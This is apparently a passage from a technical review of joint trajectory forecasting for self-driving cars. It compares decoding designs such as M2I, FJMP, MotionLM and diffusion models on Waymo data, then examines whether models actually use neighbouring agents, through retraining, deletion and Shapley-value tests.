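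In that second test, the benefit also depended on where the links were. With links only to the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle's overlap figure fell from 0.05 to 0.02, but the figure for all agents stayed at 0.99. With links between any agents whose likely paths met, the figure for all agents fell to 0.79.

Re-scoring cannot create a path that the marginal forecaster left out. If B needs to brake slightly earlier than in any of its six paths, JFP can only choose the best of the existing pairings.

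### Forecasting one agent and then the other's response

Probability theory allows a different split. A joint forecast equals a forecast for one agent multiplied by a forecast for the other that takes the first agent's future as given:

$$P(T_A, T_B \mid H, M) = P(T_A \mid H, M)\; P(T_B \mid T_A, H, M)$$

In the evenly matched merge, A goes first with probability 0.5. Given that A goes first, B goes second with probability 1, so this joint outcome has probability 0.5 and a crash has probability 0. In principle, the order of the cars in the formula does not matter.

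M2I, the model by Sun and colleagues, applies this formula to pairs of agents:

1. A network decides whether the two agents interact and, if so, which one passes first. That agent is the *influencer* and the other is the *reactor*.
2. A marginal forecaster produces $N$ paths for the influencer.
3. For each of these, a second forecaster receives the influencer's path as an extra input and produces $N$ paths for the reactor.
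4. The model multiplies the probabilities in each of the $N^2$ pairs and keeps the six likeliest.

For vehicles on Waymo's interactive validation scenes, M2I's joint minFDE at 8 seconds was 5.49 metres, compared with 6.26 metres when the same forecaster predicted each vehicle separately. For pairs with a pedestrian, M2I did no better than separate forecasts (3.61 metres against 3.59), which Sun and colleagues attribute to the small number of such interactions in the training data. When they rebuilt M2I around a simpler forecaster, the share of vehicle forecasts that overlapped fell from 42% to 20%. They also tried forecasting both vehicles' destinations jointly, but that version was limited to 80 destinations per agent, or 6,400 pairs, and its error was 11.31 metres.

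M2I's forecast of the reactor depends on how accurately it forecasts the influencer. In an ablation, the reactor's minFDE was 3.45 metres when the second forecaster had no information about the influencer's future. The error fell to 2.43 metres when it received the influencer's true future, but was 3.49 metres when it received the model's own best forecast. M2I still beats its marginal counterpart because it tries several influencer paths and keeps the most likely pairs. To avoid the problem, *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) proposes conditioning on a rough future, such as a left turn inferred from an indicator light, instead of an exact path.

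The labels of influencer and reactor are also crude. For training, Sun and colleagues label as the influencer whichever agent first reaches the point of closest approach. A driver who arrives second may still have affected the other by hesitating or pressing forward. They acknowledge that M2I assumes no mutual influence, and say that nearly all of Waymo's interactive scenes had an obvious influencer under their rule. This is weak support for the assumption, because the rule assigns an influencer whenever two paths come close. M2I's network matches the labels in 90% of cases. In an evenly matched merge, no network could predict the label better than chance, and M2I keeps only the likelier one.

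Rowe, Ethier and colleagues (2022), in *FJMP*, extend the idea to whole scenes. Their model classifies every pair of agents and draws an arrow from each influencer to its reactor. If the arrows form a loop, it deletes the least certain one. It then forecasts the agents in order along the arrows, starting with those that nobody influences:

$$P(T_1, \dots, T_n \mid H, M) = \prod_i P\big(T_i \mid T_{\mathrm{infl}(i)}, H, M\big)$$

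where $\mathrm{infl}(i)$ is the set of agents with an arrow to agent $i$. The model runs six copies of this process in parallel, so it produces six joint futures without having to prune $N^2$ pairs.

Rowe and colleagues compared FJMP with a version of the model that also forecasts jointly but decodes all agents simultaneously. On the INTERACTION dataset, FJMP cut the joint minFDE from 0.643 to 0.630 metres, or 2%, and the share of futures that contain a collision from 0.4% to 0.3%. Many interactions in the data are simply one car following another, so they also tested interacting agents that the constant-velocity model misses by at least 5 metres, where the gain was 3%. On Argoverse 2, the advantage disappeared when they removed two training aids: an extra task of forecasting all the agents directly from the encoder's output, and the use of the influencers' true paths.

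FJMP is slightly more accurate than simultaneous decoding but slower, taking 38 milliseconds to forecast a scene instead of 10. A version with four times as many arrows took 62 milliseconds and was barely more accurate. Rowe and colleagues warn that dense traffic can form long chains of cars following one another, and the model must forecast the cars in each chain one at a time.

*A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) divides the influence on one agent into two stages instead of dividing the agents into two roles. The model first builds a reference path for the agent from the expected futures of other agents, since people tend to plan around what they think others will do. It then adds local adjustments, which it learns from the difference between the reference and a forecast based on the full context.

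### Decoding whole scenes at once

Scene Transformer, by Ngiam and colleagues, outputs a fixed number of futures in a single pass, each containing a path for every agent. The same network can produce marginal or joint forecasts, depending on whether training uses the best future for each agent separately, as in marginal scoring, or the single best future for all agents together, as in joint scoring.

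Suppose a recording shows A going first and B yielding. Under the joint objective, training picks the one future that best fits both cars and corrects both paths in it, so that future comes to represent this outcome. Under the marginal objective, training may correct A's path in future 1 and B's path in future 4, so no single future has to contain both corrected paths.

On Waymo's interactive validation scenes, joint training cut the joint minFDE from 2.60 to 2.17 metres and halved the overlap rate, with no extra computation when the model runs. But it made the forecasts for individual agents worse. In the test by Luo and colleagues that covered every agent, the minFDE for single agents was 0.81 metres for the marginal version and 1.58 for the joint version. A likely reason is that a few complete scenes cannot cover every combination of separate events. Four unrelated merges with two outcomes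 each have 16 combinations, and six scenes can show at most six of them. A marginal model needs only two paths per car to cover both outcomes of each merge.

Later models still use one query per complete scene. QCNeXt, for example, uses learned embeddings that each represent one future of all the agents together.

*RetroMotion* (2025) combines marginal and joint decoding, so that only interacting agents need a joint forecast. It first forecasts six marginal paths for each of up to eight agents. For an interacting pair, A and B, a second decoder turns these paths back into queries and pairs them by index, so that A's first path is matched with B's first. The six pairs exchange information with the other 30 through attention, and the decoder then produces six joint futures. The end of A's marginal path can therefore affect the start of B's joint path, which helps if B must brake early because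 A will cut in later.

On the validation scenes, the joint decoder had an mAP of 0.244 and a joint minFDE of 1.87 metres. Scoring the marginal paths from the first stage as if they were joint forecasts gave 0.180 and 2.01 metres. This comparison probably overstates the joint decoder's advantage, because the marginal paths are only an intermediate step and get half the weight of the joint ones in training. With the joint decoder, Waymo's overlap rate fell only from 22.0% to 20.2%. A forecast takes about 60 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor.

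The researchers also tested whether the second decoder adapts to the scene. They replaced the last four seconds of every marginal path on Argoverse 2 with a quarter-circle left turn, drawn without regard to the road or other traffic. Of these artificial turns, 64% stayed on the road and 23% overlapped another agent. After the second decoder processed them, 85% stayed on the road and 18% overlapped another agent. The second decoder evidently uses the map to correct bad paths, but it does less to reduce conflicts with other agents.

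Some models also use an explicit description of how agents pass one another. BeTop (2024) learns to forecast the *topology* of a scene, meaning how the agents' paths wind around each other. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes a simple version of this by adding up the changes in the direction from one car to the other over the forecast. Suppose A is 20 metres west of a crossing and heading east, B is 30 metres south of it and heading north, and each drives 50 metres. A crosses first, and the direction from B to A turns 157 degrees clockwise. If the starting distances are swapped, B crosses first and the direction turns 157 degrees anticlockwise.

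Huang and colleagues sort these angles into three behaviours: yielding, neutral and aggressive. The sign of the angle also depends on which side the other car comes from, so the sign alone does not identify who yields. If B approached from the north, for example, A going first would produce an anticlockwise turn. Three possible relations with each of ten neighbours give 59,049 combinations, so CogDrive considers only the nearest neighbours.

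### Generating motion step by step

*MotionLM* works like a language model, which writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word, but it chooses *motion tokens* instead of words. Each token describes a car's movement over half a second. There are 169 tokens, one for each combination of 13 options along two axes. The middle option repeats the previous movement, and each step away from it changes the movement by about 0.28 metres. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in half a second. The middle token moves it another 5 metres, and a token two steps lower moves it about 4.4 metres.

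A forecast for two agents over eight seconds proceeds as follows:

1. The model encodes the scene from each agent's point of view.
2. For each agent, it computes a probability for every token and draws one at random.
3. It adds both tokens to the record of what has happened, which both agents' next choices depend on.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 sixteen times, which produces one *rollout*, a complete joint future.
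5. It generates many rollouts, groups similar ones into six joint forecasts, and gives each a probability based on its group.

The two agents' tokens for the same half-second are independent. The justification is that drivers need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes. In the merge, A and B may both keep going during the first half-second. At the next step, each car's token depends on what the other has just done, so one can yield before they collide.

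MotionLM tests the effect of interaction by varying how often the agents' tokens can influence each other. The two forecast vehicles overlapped in 4.0% of the interactive validation scenes when the tokens never interacted, and in 2.9% when they interacted every half-second. The distance error changed less, with a single model's joint minFDE falling from 2.48 to 2.39 metres. The standard deviation across eight training runs was about 0.03 metres. Combining the rollouts of all eight models reduced the error to 1.98 metres, a much larger gain than interaction produced. MotionLM's published test results use such an ensemble.

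Computation increases with the number of rollouts. With one trained model forecasting two agents, 32 rollouts took 27.5 milliseconds and 256 took 137.7, while the joint minFDE fell only from 2.49 to 2.40 metres. Each rollout also takes more computation when there are more agents. Over eight seconds, two agents have 32 tokens and eight agents have 128, so attention compares 16 times as many pairs of tokens.

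Step-by-step generation also suits traffic simulation, where an agent must react to what has just happened. Rahmani and colleagues treat simulation separately from joint forecasting and distinguish two designs. A centralised simulator uses one model to produce the next state of every agent, while a decentralised one gives each agent its own learned policy.

### Removing noise from all the paths together

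*Diffusion* models learn to remove random noise from distorted copies of recorded paths. To make a forecast, the model starts with pure noise for every agent and cleans all the paths together in many small steps, guided by the map and the agents' histories. Each new sample of noise leads to a different joint future. In the merge, if a partly cleaned draft puts A slightly ahead, the remaining steps can move B back to fit.

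MotionDiffuser applied this method to pairs of agents in 2023. Its joint minFDE on Waymo's interactive test scenes was 1.95 metres, close to JFP's and MotionLM's. The network runs again for every cleaning step, and a forecast takes 409 milliseconds, according to *RetroMotion*. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres in that time.

*TrajFlow* (2025) uses *flow matching*, a related method in which the network learns which direction moves noise towards realistic paths, and so needs fewer, larger steps. On Waymo's single-agent test set, it beat ten earlier models on every accuracy measure without an ensemble. On the 2025 interaction leaderboard, it scored below the winner, Parallel ModeSeq, which decodes whole scenes directly.

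### Comparing the designs on Waymo's interactive scenes

The next table gives results on the interactive test set, averaged over forecasts at 3, 5 and 8 seconds and over the three types of road user. The figures come from compilations in *RetroMotion* and *MotionLM*. The leaderboard has since switched from mAP to soft mAP, so these scores are not comparable with those of the 2025 challenge.

| Model | How it forms a joint forecast | mAP (higher is better) | Joint minFDE | Overlap rate |
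|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer | whole scenes at once | 0.119 | 2.19 m | 20.7% |
| M2I | influencer, then reactor | 0.124 | 2.83 m | – |
| MotionDiffuser | diffusion | 0.195 | 1.95 m | 20.0% |
| MTR | multiplies marginal forecasts | 0.204 | 2.06 m | – |
| JFP | re-scores pairs | 0.205 | 1.99 m | 18.4% |
| MotionLM | motion tokens, eight models | 0.218 | 2.01 m | 18.2% |
| QCNeXt | whole scenes at once | 0.235 | 1.68 m | 19.5% |
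| RetroMotion | marginal paths, then joint | 0.240 | 1.96 m | 20.2% |
| BeTop | forecasts topology as well | 0.241 | 2.27 m | 17.0% |

A model's ranking depends more on its overall quality than on its type of decoder. MTR multiplies marginal probabilities, yet its mAP is almost equal to JFP's. The comparisons that show a clear benefit from joint decoding keep the rest of the model fixed, as Luo and colleagues did with MultiPath++. Whole-scene decoding produced one of the weakest results in the table but also the lowest distance error, and the 2025 winner is based on it.

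Combining models by type of road user helps too. Because BeTop did better on cyclists, *RetroMotion* also tests a system that uses its own models for vehicles and pedestrians and a copy of BeTop for cyclists. This improved the mAP from 0.240 to 0.252 but worsened the minFDE to 2.09 metres.

The overlap rates hardly differ on Waymo's measure because it also counts a forecast agent's contact with any other object, using that object's recorded path. *MotionLM* reports rates that count only overlaps between the two forecast agents. On the test set, these were 7.5% for Waymo's simple baseline, 4.3% for Scene Transformer, 2.7% for JFP and 2.6% for MotionLM. Most of the 18% on Waymo's measure therefore involves other objects, because forecasting two agents jointly does not make their paths consistent with the paths of anything else.

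### Observing an action and imposing one

Several of these models can also forecast what B will do given a particular future for A. JFP does it by ruling out all of A's other paths, and Scene Transformer by including A's future among its inputs. When A is the ego vehicle, a planner could use these forecasts to compare several paths for A and choose one to which B responds well. But B's response to an action that A was observed to take can differ from its response to the same action imposed by the planner.

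Suppose the training data contain 100 merges. In 50 of them B eased off and A went ahead. In the other 50 B held its speed and A waited. Whenever A went first, B yielded, so the model correctly learns that

$$P(\text{B yields} \mid \text{A goes first}) = 1$$

A planner that relies on this figure will rate going first as safe. If it then sends A first in all 100 merges, that includes the 50 where B was going to hold its speed. Some of those 50 drivers will brake in time, but others may not. The planner instead needs $P(\text{B yields} \mid do(\text{A goes first}))$, where *do* means that A goes first regardless of what B is doing. Here it equals 0.5 plus half the fraction of those 50 drivers who brake in time.

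In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) used a simulation to show the difference between conditioning on a robot car's path and imposing that path. The robot car and a human-driven car both started 15 metres from a collision point, the robot at 5 metres per second and the human at 8, and the robot then accelerated hard. A standard formula for driver behaviour, with random variation, controlled the human's car. When they computed the human's response by conditioning on the robot's path, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they imposed the same path and ran the simulation forward, the human sometimes did not yield and, when yielding, braked much later.

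Conditioning a forecast on the ego vehicle's future path makes other drivers react as though they knew the whole path in advance, but real drivers can react only to what has already happened. The ego vehicle's movements between 2 and 6 seconds ahead should therefore have no effect on a forecast of another car's first 2 seconds. Tang and colleagues tested this on the nuScenes data with Trajectron++, which can take the ego vehicle's future path as an input. They measured the effect of each two-second segment of the path with its *Shapley value*, the average improvement from adding that segment to every combination of the others.

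The two later segments accounted for about 39% of the improvement in average error over the first 2 seconds, though they should have accounted for none. The information leaked through a part of the network that summarised the whole path before forecasting began. Closing that route removed the effect and barely changed the minFDE (from 3.76 metres to 3.72), but worsened the NLL from 1.61 to 1.77. A benchmark ranked by NLL would therefore have placed the model with the leak higher.

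*MotionLM* reports a similar result on Waymo's data. The model generates motion in time order, so A's path can be fixed while B's tokens depend only on what A has done so far. This raised B's soft mAP by 3.7% over a marginal forecast. Exposing A's entire future from the start raised it by 8.2%, so more than half of that apparent benefit came from information that B's driver could not have had. In one scene, the fixed path was that of a car that slows to a stop behind another. With the full future exposed, the model forecast that the car in front would stop as well. Given only the fixed car's motion so far, it forecast that the car in front would drive on.

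The mistake could be dangerous for an ego vehicle waiting behind another car. In recordings, a car that moves off from behind another usually does so because the car in front has moved. A model that conditions on the ego vehicle's whole path will forecast that the car in front moves whenever the ego vehicle does, and the planner may drive into it. M2I has the same weakness if a planner uses it this way, because it forecasts the reactor from the influencer's complete path. Sun and colleagues suggest varying that path to explore what would happen in simulations. The weakness does not affect M2I's joint forecasts, where M2I forecasts the influencer's path instead of being given it.

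Generating motion in time order removes one source of error, but a model can still mistake a shared cause, such as a red light, for one car's influence on another. The *MotionLM* team do not claim to have modelled cause and effect, because recordings cannot rule out such hidden causes. A planner may also try paths that no driver in the data would have taken, and the model has no examples of how others respond to them. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a module that detects plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner does not rely on forecasts for them.

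## Whether models use the interactions they are given

A model can have an interaction encoder and still make much the same forecasts without any neighbours. Researchers check for this by removing the neighbours and measuring how much the forecast error rises. In some tests the error does not change, and in others it rises by more than a quarter. One reason for the difference is that researchers can remove neighbours before or after training, and the two methods measure different things.

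### Retraining and deletion

In a *retraining test*, researchers train one version of a model with information about neighbours and another without it, then compare their errors. The difference shows how much this kind of model can gain from information about neighbours, given the available data. It does not show what the version with neighbours relies on, because the other version may get much of the same information from other inputs. For example, if a car has begun to slow down behind another, its own past motion already reflects much of the effect of the car in front.

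In a *deletion test*, researchers train one model with neighbours and then delete some or all of them from its input. This measures how much its forecasts depend on the neighbours, but the error may also rise because such sparse scenes were rare in training.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this second effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their network classified 76.7% of the pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a constant value. A network trained from scratch on the damaged pictures still reached 63.5%, so more than four fifths of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information.

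Retraining can have the opposite effect and make a deleted input look less important than it was. Hooker and colleagues warn that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that a retrained model can make up for the deleted input by learning from information that the original model never used.

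| Result | Retraining test | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises | The model can learn something from neighbours that its other inputs do not supply | The trained model depends on neighbours, or handles unfamiliar scenes badly |
| Error stays the same | Neighbours add nothing new, or the model failed to learn from them | The trained model's accuracy does not depend on neighbours |

Like Tolstaya and colleagues' measure, neither test can tell influence from a shared cause such as a red light.

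### Retraining tests on pedestrians

Schöller and colleagues separately trained three versions each of a small feed-forward network and the recurrent network RED on ETH/UCY. One version received no information about neighbours, one received the past positions of the 12 nearest people, and one received those people's true positions over the whole forecast horizon. The table gives average and final errors in metres.

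| Network | No neighbours | Neighbours' histories | Neighbours' true futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.42 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.86 |
| RED | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.90 |

Both networks did worst when given the neighbours' histories, and even the neighbours' true futures gave no clear gain. In one scene, the feed-forward network was given the true futures of a group of people standing still, yet it forecast a path straight into them. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions between people either are not predictable or have only a small average effect on a path.

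A third possibility is that the networks learned badly. A perfect learner could not do worse with more information, since it could always ignore the extra input. The neighbours' histories add 192 numbers (12 people, eight positions, two coordinates) to an input that otherwise has fewer than 20, and the recordings contain fewer than 2,000 people. Neither network had an interaction encoder, and each received the neighbours as a plain list ordered by distance. The test therefore shows that these networks could not benefit from information about neighbours, but it does not rule out that other networks could.

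Specialised encoders have not clearly done better on the same data, as the ablation of Social GAN's pooling showed. Uhlemann and colleagues also found that Social GAN did slightly better without its pooling. They used that version in their comparison, so its forecasts there don't take neighbours into account.

Distance errors may also miss what an encoder contributes. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), a review, describes tests on TrajNet++ that compared several ways of combining neighbours' paths. Attention gave lower errors than max-pooling or joining the vectors, and its advantage was especially large in collision rates.

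### Retraining tests on cars

On Argoverse 1, adding the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind and a count of neighbours as inputs barely changed a recurrent network's final error and left its average error and miss rate unchanged. But these features cannot represent a car arriving from the side at a merge, and the three-second horizon leaves little time for another driver's choice to matter, so the result is weak evidence about whether richer encoders use interactions.

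The Waymo dataset paper reports a stronger test. It compares a recurrent network trained with and without a graph that connects all the agents, and repeats the comparison with different map inputs. The figures below are errors in metres for the best of six guesses over eight seconds, first without the graph and then with it. On the interactive scenes they are joint errors for pairs of agents, so the pedestrian column covers pairs that include a pedestrian.

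| Scenes and other inputs | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no map | 2.63 → 1.67 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 1.86 → 1.50 |
| Standard, map and signals | 1.52 → 1.34 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 1.34 → 1.26 |
| Interactive, no map | 4.16 → 2.89 | 2.45 → 2.22 | 4.00 → 3.75 |
| Interactive, map and signals | 2.92 → 2.42 | 2.69 → 2.73 | 3.24 → 3.16 |

Without a map, the graph cut the vehicle error by 31% on the interactive scenes and by 37% on the standard ones. With the map and signals, it cut the error by 17% and 12%. Much of what a model without a map learns from other cars is therefore probably where the lanes run and whether traffic is moving. The reduction that remains with the map and signals is larger on the interactive scenes, as one would expect if it came from drivers' effects on one another.

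For pedestrians, the graph made almost no difference on the standard scenes. On the interactive scenes, it reduced the error by 9% without a map but increased it slightly with the map and signals. The interactive figures are less certain for pedestrians than for vehicles, because pairs with a pedestrian are a small part of the interactive set.

More recent ablations on driving data usually remove one component instead of all neighbours, so they only partly show whether models use interactions. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) removes a set of specialised transformations for messages from neighbours, but the model can still exchange messages in a simpler form. The removal raised minADE on Argoverse by 0.013 metres, or about 2%, and minFDE by 0.032 metres. *ProgD* (2025) tests a joint decoder on Argoverse 2 that tracks how agents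 relate to each other and to the lanes as the forecast unfolds. Removing either kind of relation lowered accuracy, and removing the lane relations lowered it more.

### Shapley values

Deletion tests need a rule for dividing credit among neighbours, because deleting one at a time can miss an effect that two produce together. Suppose a car stops for two pedestrians on a crossing. If a model receives neither pedestrian, it forecasts that the car drives on, and its error is 6 metres. If it receives one or both, its error is 1 metre. Deleting only one pedestrian therefore changes nothing, which would suggest that neither matters.

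The Shapley value, which Tang and colleagues used for segments of the ego vehicle's path, solves this by averaging over every order in which a researcher could add the neighbours. In half of the orders a given pedestrian comes first and cuts the error by 5 metres. In the other half that pedestrian comes second and cuts it by nothing. Each pedestrian's value is therefore 2.5 metres, and the two values add up to the full 5. If $L(S)$ is the model's error when it receives only the inputs in the set $S$, the value of input $j$ among $n$ inputs is

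$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[L(S) - L(S \cup \{j\})\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. A positive value means that the input improves the forecast on average, and a negative value means that it makes the forecast worse. An exact calculation needs a forecast for every subset, which is more than 16 million subsets for 24 inputs, so researchers often sample random orders instead.

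### The interaction score of Makansi and colleagues

Makansi and colleagues applied this method to two graph models, Trajectron++ and Social-STGCNN, and to PECNet, which first forecasts where a person will end up. The inputs were the agent's own past and each of its neighbours. They removed a neighbour by cutting its edge in the graph, and removed the agent's own past by replacing it with that of someone standing still. They measured error with the negative log-likelihood, or with the minADE for PECNet, which gives no probabilities.

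Neighbours differ from case to case, and most of them have no effect, so an average over all of them would hide the one that counts. The *social interaction score* therefore takes the largest value among the neighbours in each case and averages it over all cases:

$$I = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_{j}\, \phi_j^{(m)}$$

where $M$ is the number of cases and $j$ runs over the neighbours in case $m$. Picking the largest value tends to exaggerate the role of neighbours, since random variation alone will make some values positive. A score near zero is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model gets little accuracy from them.

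On ETH/UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, the neighbours' scores were close to zero. A random agent that Makansi and colleagues copied in from another time or scene scored almost the same as the real neighbours. Deleting every neighbour left Trajectron++'s average error unchanged on the Stanford and nuScenes data and raised it from 0.30 to 0.31 metres on ETH/UCY. The flaw in Trajectron++'s released code may partly explain the ETH/UCY result, since neighbours are less useful for prediction if an agent's own input contains information about its next step. The flaw would not explain PECNet's score.

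The same methods gave very different results on SportVU, a set of recordings of professional basketball. Without the other players and the ball, Trajectron++'s average error rose from 4.86 to 6.62 and its final error from 5.31 to 8.98, in the dataset's units. The average error of the variant with a separate edge for each neighbour rose more, from 4.78 to 7.49. Real players also had much higher contribution scores than random ones. In one passage of play, a player's own past was the only input that contributed much. In another, a counter-attack, three other players and the ball contributed more than the player's past.

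So the encoders can learn interaction when it helps them predict the data. Makansi and colleagues blame the standard benchmarks, which they call suboptimal for testing interaction. They also caution that a value near zero does not prove that people in the scene did not affect one another, because the model may have failed to learn a real effect.

It is much easier to show that a forecast reacts to a neighbour than to show that the reaction makes it more accurate. Wong and colleagues tested a later version of SocialCircle by adding an artificial person to real scenes. The forecast changed more when the added person was closer, and far more when they were below the walker in the image than when they were above. Nobody knows how the walker would have responded to the added person, so the experiment cannot show whether the new forecasts were right. The attention weights that Vivekanandan and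 colleagues inspected have a similar limit.

### Asking people which agents matter

In the tests so far, no one knew which neighbours should have mattered. For *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), human labellers watched 20-second recordings from Waymo's validation data and marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in the position of Waymo's own vehicle. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as *causal* if any one of them marked it. Labellers were told to include an agent when in doubt.

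On average, only 13% of agents were causal. Causal agents were on average 28 metres from the vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all agents. Labellers agreed unanimously on most of the causal agents, but only one labeller marked each of the 24% with the least agreement.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted different groups of agents and used MultiPath++, Scene Transformer and Wayformer, another attention-based model, to forecast the path of Waymo's vehicle. The table gives the results for MultiPath++, with errors averaged over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

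| Agents deleted | minADE | Average size of change per case | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.376 m | – | – |
| All causal agents | 0.425 m | 0.153 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal agents | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 43.0% |
| As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.378 m | 0.062 m | 49.6% |
| All agents that never move | 0.387 m | 0.094 m | 51.0% |

The "average size of change" ignores whether the error rises or falls. If one case improves by 30 centimetres and another worsens by 30, the average error stays the same, but the average size of change is 30 centimetres. Roelofs and colleagues emphasise this measure and found that, across the models they tested, deleting all non-causal agents changed the error by 25 to 38% of its original value, although by their labels the deletion should have changed nothing.

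The average error rose by only 2 to 8%, however, so most of these changes cancelled out. When the number of deleted agents was equal, deleting causal agents moved MultiPath++'s forecasts more than twice as far as deleting non-causal ones, so the model evidently distinguished the two groups to some extent. When the deleted agents were few and irrelevant, 49.6% of cases improved, which is what random variation in the forecasts would produce.

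Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations for the wobble and some evidence for each:

- **Overfitting.** A version of MultiPath++ that had trained for too long was more sensitive to the deletions. More training data reduced the sensitivity, from 37% of the original error with a tenth of the data to 25% with all of it.
- **Unfamiliar scenes.** The models changed their forecasts more when a larger share of the agents disappeared.
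- **Agents in place of the map.** After the deletion, some forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road. The models had a detailed map, but they may have used parked and passing cars to work out where the road was.
- **Lost modes.** In some of the largest failures, the deletion removed a whole manoeuvre, such as the right turn that the vehicle made, from the six guesses.

Results for agents that never move support the overfitting explanation. Deleting these agents from the input of a Scene Transformer trained to forecast all agents jointly lowered its error from 0.493 to 0.462 metres. Randomly dropping them during training lowered MultiPath++'s error on complete scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 metres, whereas randomly dropping agents regardless of whether they moved raised it to 0.948 metres.

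### Objections to the labels

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, dispute what these deletions show. The labels leave out indirect effects because the instructions did not ask for them. For example, if the first car in a queue of five brakes, the vehicle behind the queue will soon brake too. The deletions also remove agents in groups, although the labellers judged them one by one. In simulations, removing more than two individually unimportant neighbours often changed the path of the agent at the centre of the scene. A model may therefore be right to change its forecast after a mass deletion.

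Rahimi and colleagues used a simulator of people avoiding one another. They ran each scene with and without one person to see how that person's presence truly changed another's path. They then trained recent forecasting models on the simulated scenes and compared the change in each model's forecast when the person was removed with the true change.

The models' errors in estimating a person's effect ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 for people with no real effect, from 0.33 to 0.72 for people with a direct effect, and from 0.35 to 0.72 for people who acted indirectly, through someone else. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that models already cope with irrelevant neighbours and mainly fail by underestimating the relevant ones, especially indirect ones.

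Only the claim about underestimation is well supported. A model that ignored everyone would show the same pattern, because it would be almost perfect on people who have no effect and badly wrong about the others. The simulator also moves people without randomness, so the task is more predictable than real traffic.

Their remedy adds a training task on simulated scenes, in which the model learns to rank neighbours by their true effect. This lowered the average error on basketball recordings from 0.562 to 0.544 metres. Dropping irrelevant neighbours during training, the method that helped MultiPath++, raised the error slightly to 0.569 metres.

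### Helpful and harmful neighbours

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) applied Shapley values to newer models. They computed a value for every neighbour in a scene, using negative log-likelihood as the error. They call a neighbour that improves the forecast a *super agent* and one that makes it worse a *confounding agent*. They then evaluated each trained model with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones and with none.

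The models include MTR and EDA on Waymo's data and QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes. BeTop forecasts pairs of agents on Waymo's interactive scenes, and for this model Jost and colleagues deleted only the agents around the pair. The table gives the minADE in metres, with the standard deviation over five training runs (three for BeTop). The nuScenes figures are for the best of ten guesses.

| Model | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
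|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.700 ± 0.026 | 0.695 ± 0.026 | 0.893 ± 0.085 |
| EDA | 0.673 ± 0.003 | 0.667 ± 0.007 | 0.841 ± 0.050 |
| BeTop | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 0.912 ± 0.016 | 1.221 ± 0.019 |
| QEANet | 1.053 ± 0.010 | 0.961 ± 0.012 | 1.116 ± 0.014 |
| LAformer | 0.948 ± 0.012 | 0.882 ± 0.012 | 1.024 ± 0.013 |

Deleting every neighbour raised MTR's error by 28% and its miss rate from 16% to 25%. MTR clearly depends on neighbours, unlike the models that Makansi and colleagues tested on the standard benchmarks. Yet every model's error was lowest when only the helpful neighbours were kept. Compared with using all neighbours, this reduced the error by 7 to 9% for BeTop, QEANet and LAformer, but by less than 1% for MTR, which is a fifth of the spread between training runs.

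Jost and colleagues say that the good and bad contributions of neighbours nearly cancel out, leaving only a marginal gain. That fits the nuScenes models, which lose 6 to 8% without neighbours, but not the three Waymo models, which lose 24 to 28%.

They also tested whether copies of the same model agree on which agents are helpful. They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each copy gave consistent answers when run repeatedly, but agreement between copies was close to chance. For MTR, agents that human labellers had marked as causal in *Causal Agents* were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and non-causal agents were as likely to improve it as to worsen it.

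A forecasting model is hard to trust in a car if its use of neighbours depends on the random start of its training. Jost and colleagues also cite research in which small changes to agents' recorded past movements made models more likely to forecast paths that collide.

### How much of the gain is built in

The comparison with "helpful ones only" needs care because, as Jost and colleagues state, researchers must know the true future to decide which neighbours are helpful. Choosing inputs that reduce the error and then measuring the error on the same cases will show a gain even if the inputs are worthless.

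Suppose a car has ten neighbours that carry no information about its future. Including each one still shifts the model's forecast slightly, and each shift is equally likely to raise or lower the error by 1 centimetre. On average, the error with all ten is the same as with none. If we use the recorded future to keep only the neighbours that lowered the error, we will keep about five, and the error will fall by about 5 centimetres. Keeping only the "helpful" neighbours can therefore give a lower error than keeping all or none, even when no neighbour carries useful information.

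In this example, the neighbours that help would also vary at random between separately trained copies of the model, as they did with QEANet. This suggests that much of QEANet's 9% gain comes from the selection. The gain cannot all be noise, because QEANet loses accuracy when every neighbour is removed, and that comparison involves no selection.

A fairer test would choose the helpful neighbours with one trained copy and score the forecasts of another, or choose them using only past data. QEANet's copies agree so little that choosing with another copy would probably bring only a small gain. The 7 to 9% is better read as an upper limit on what a perfect filter could achieve with these models than as a gain a vehicle could get in practice.

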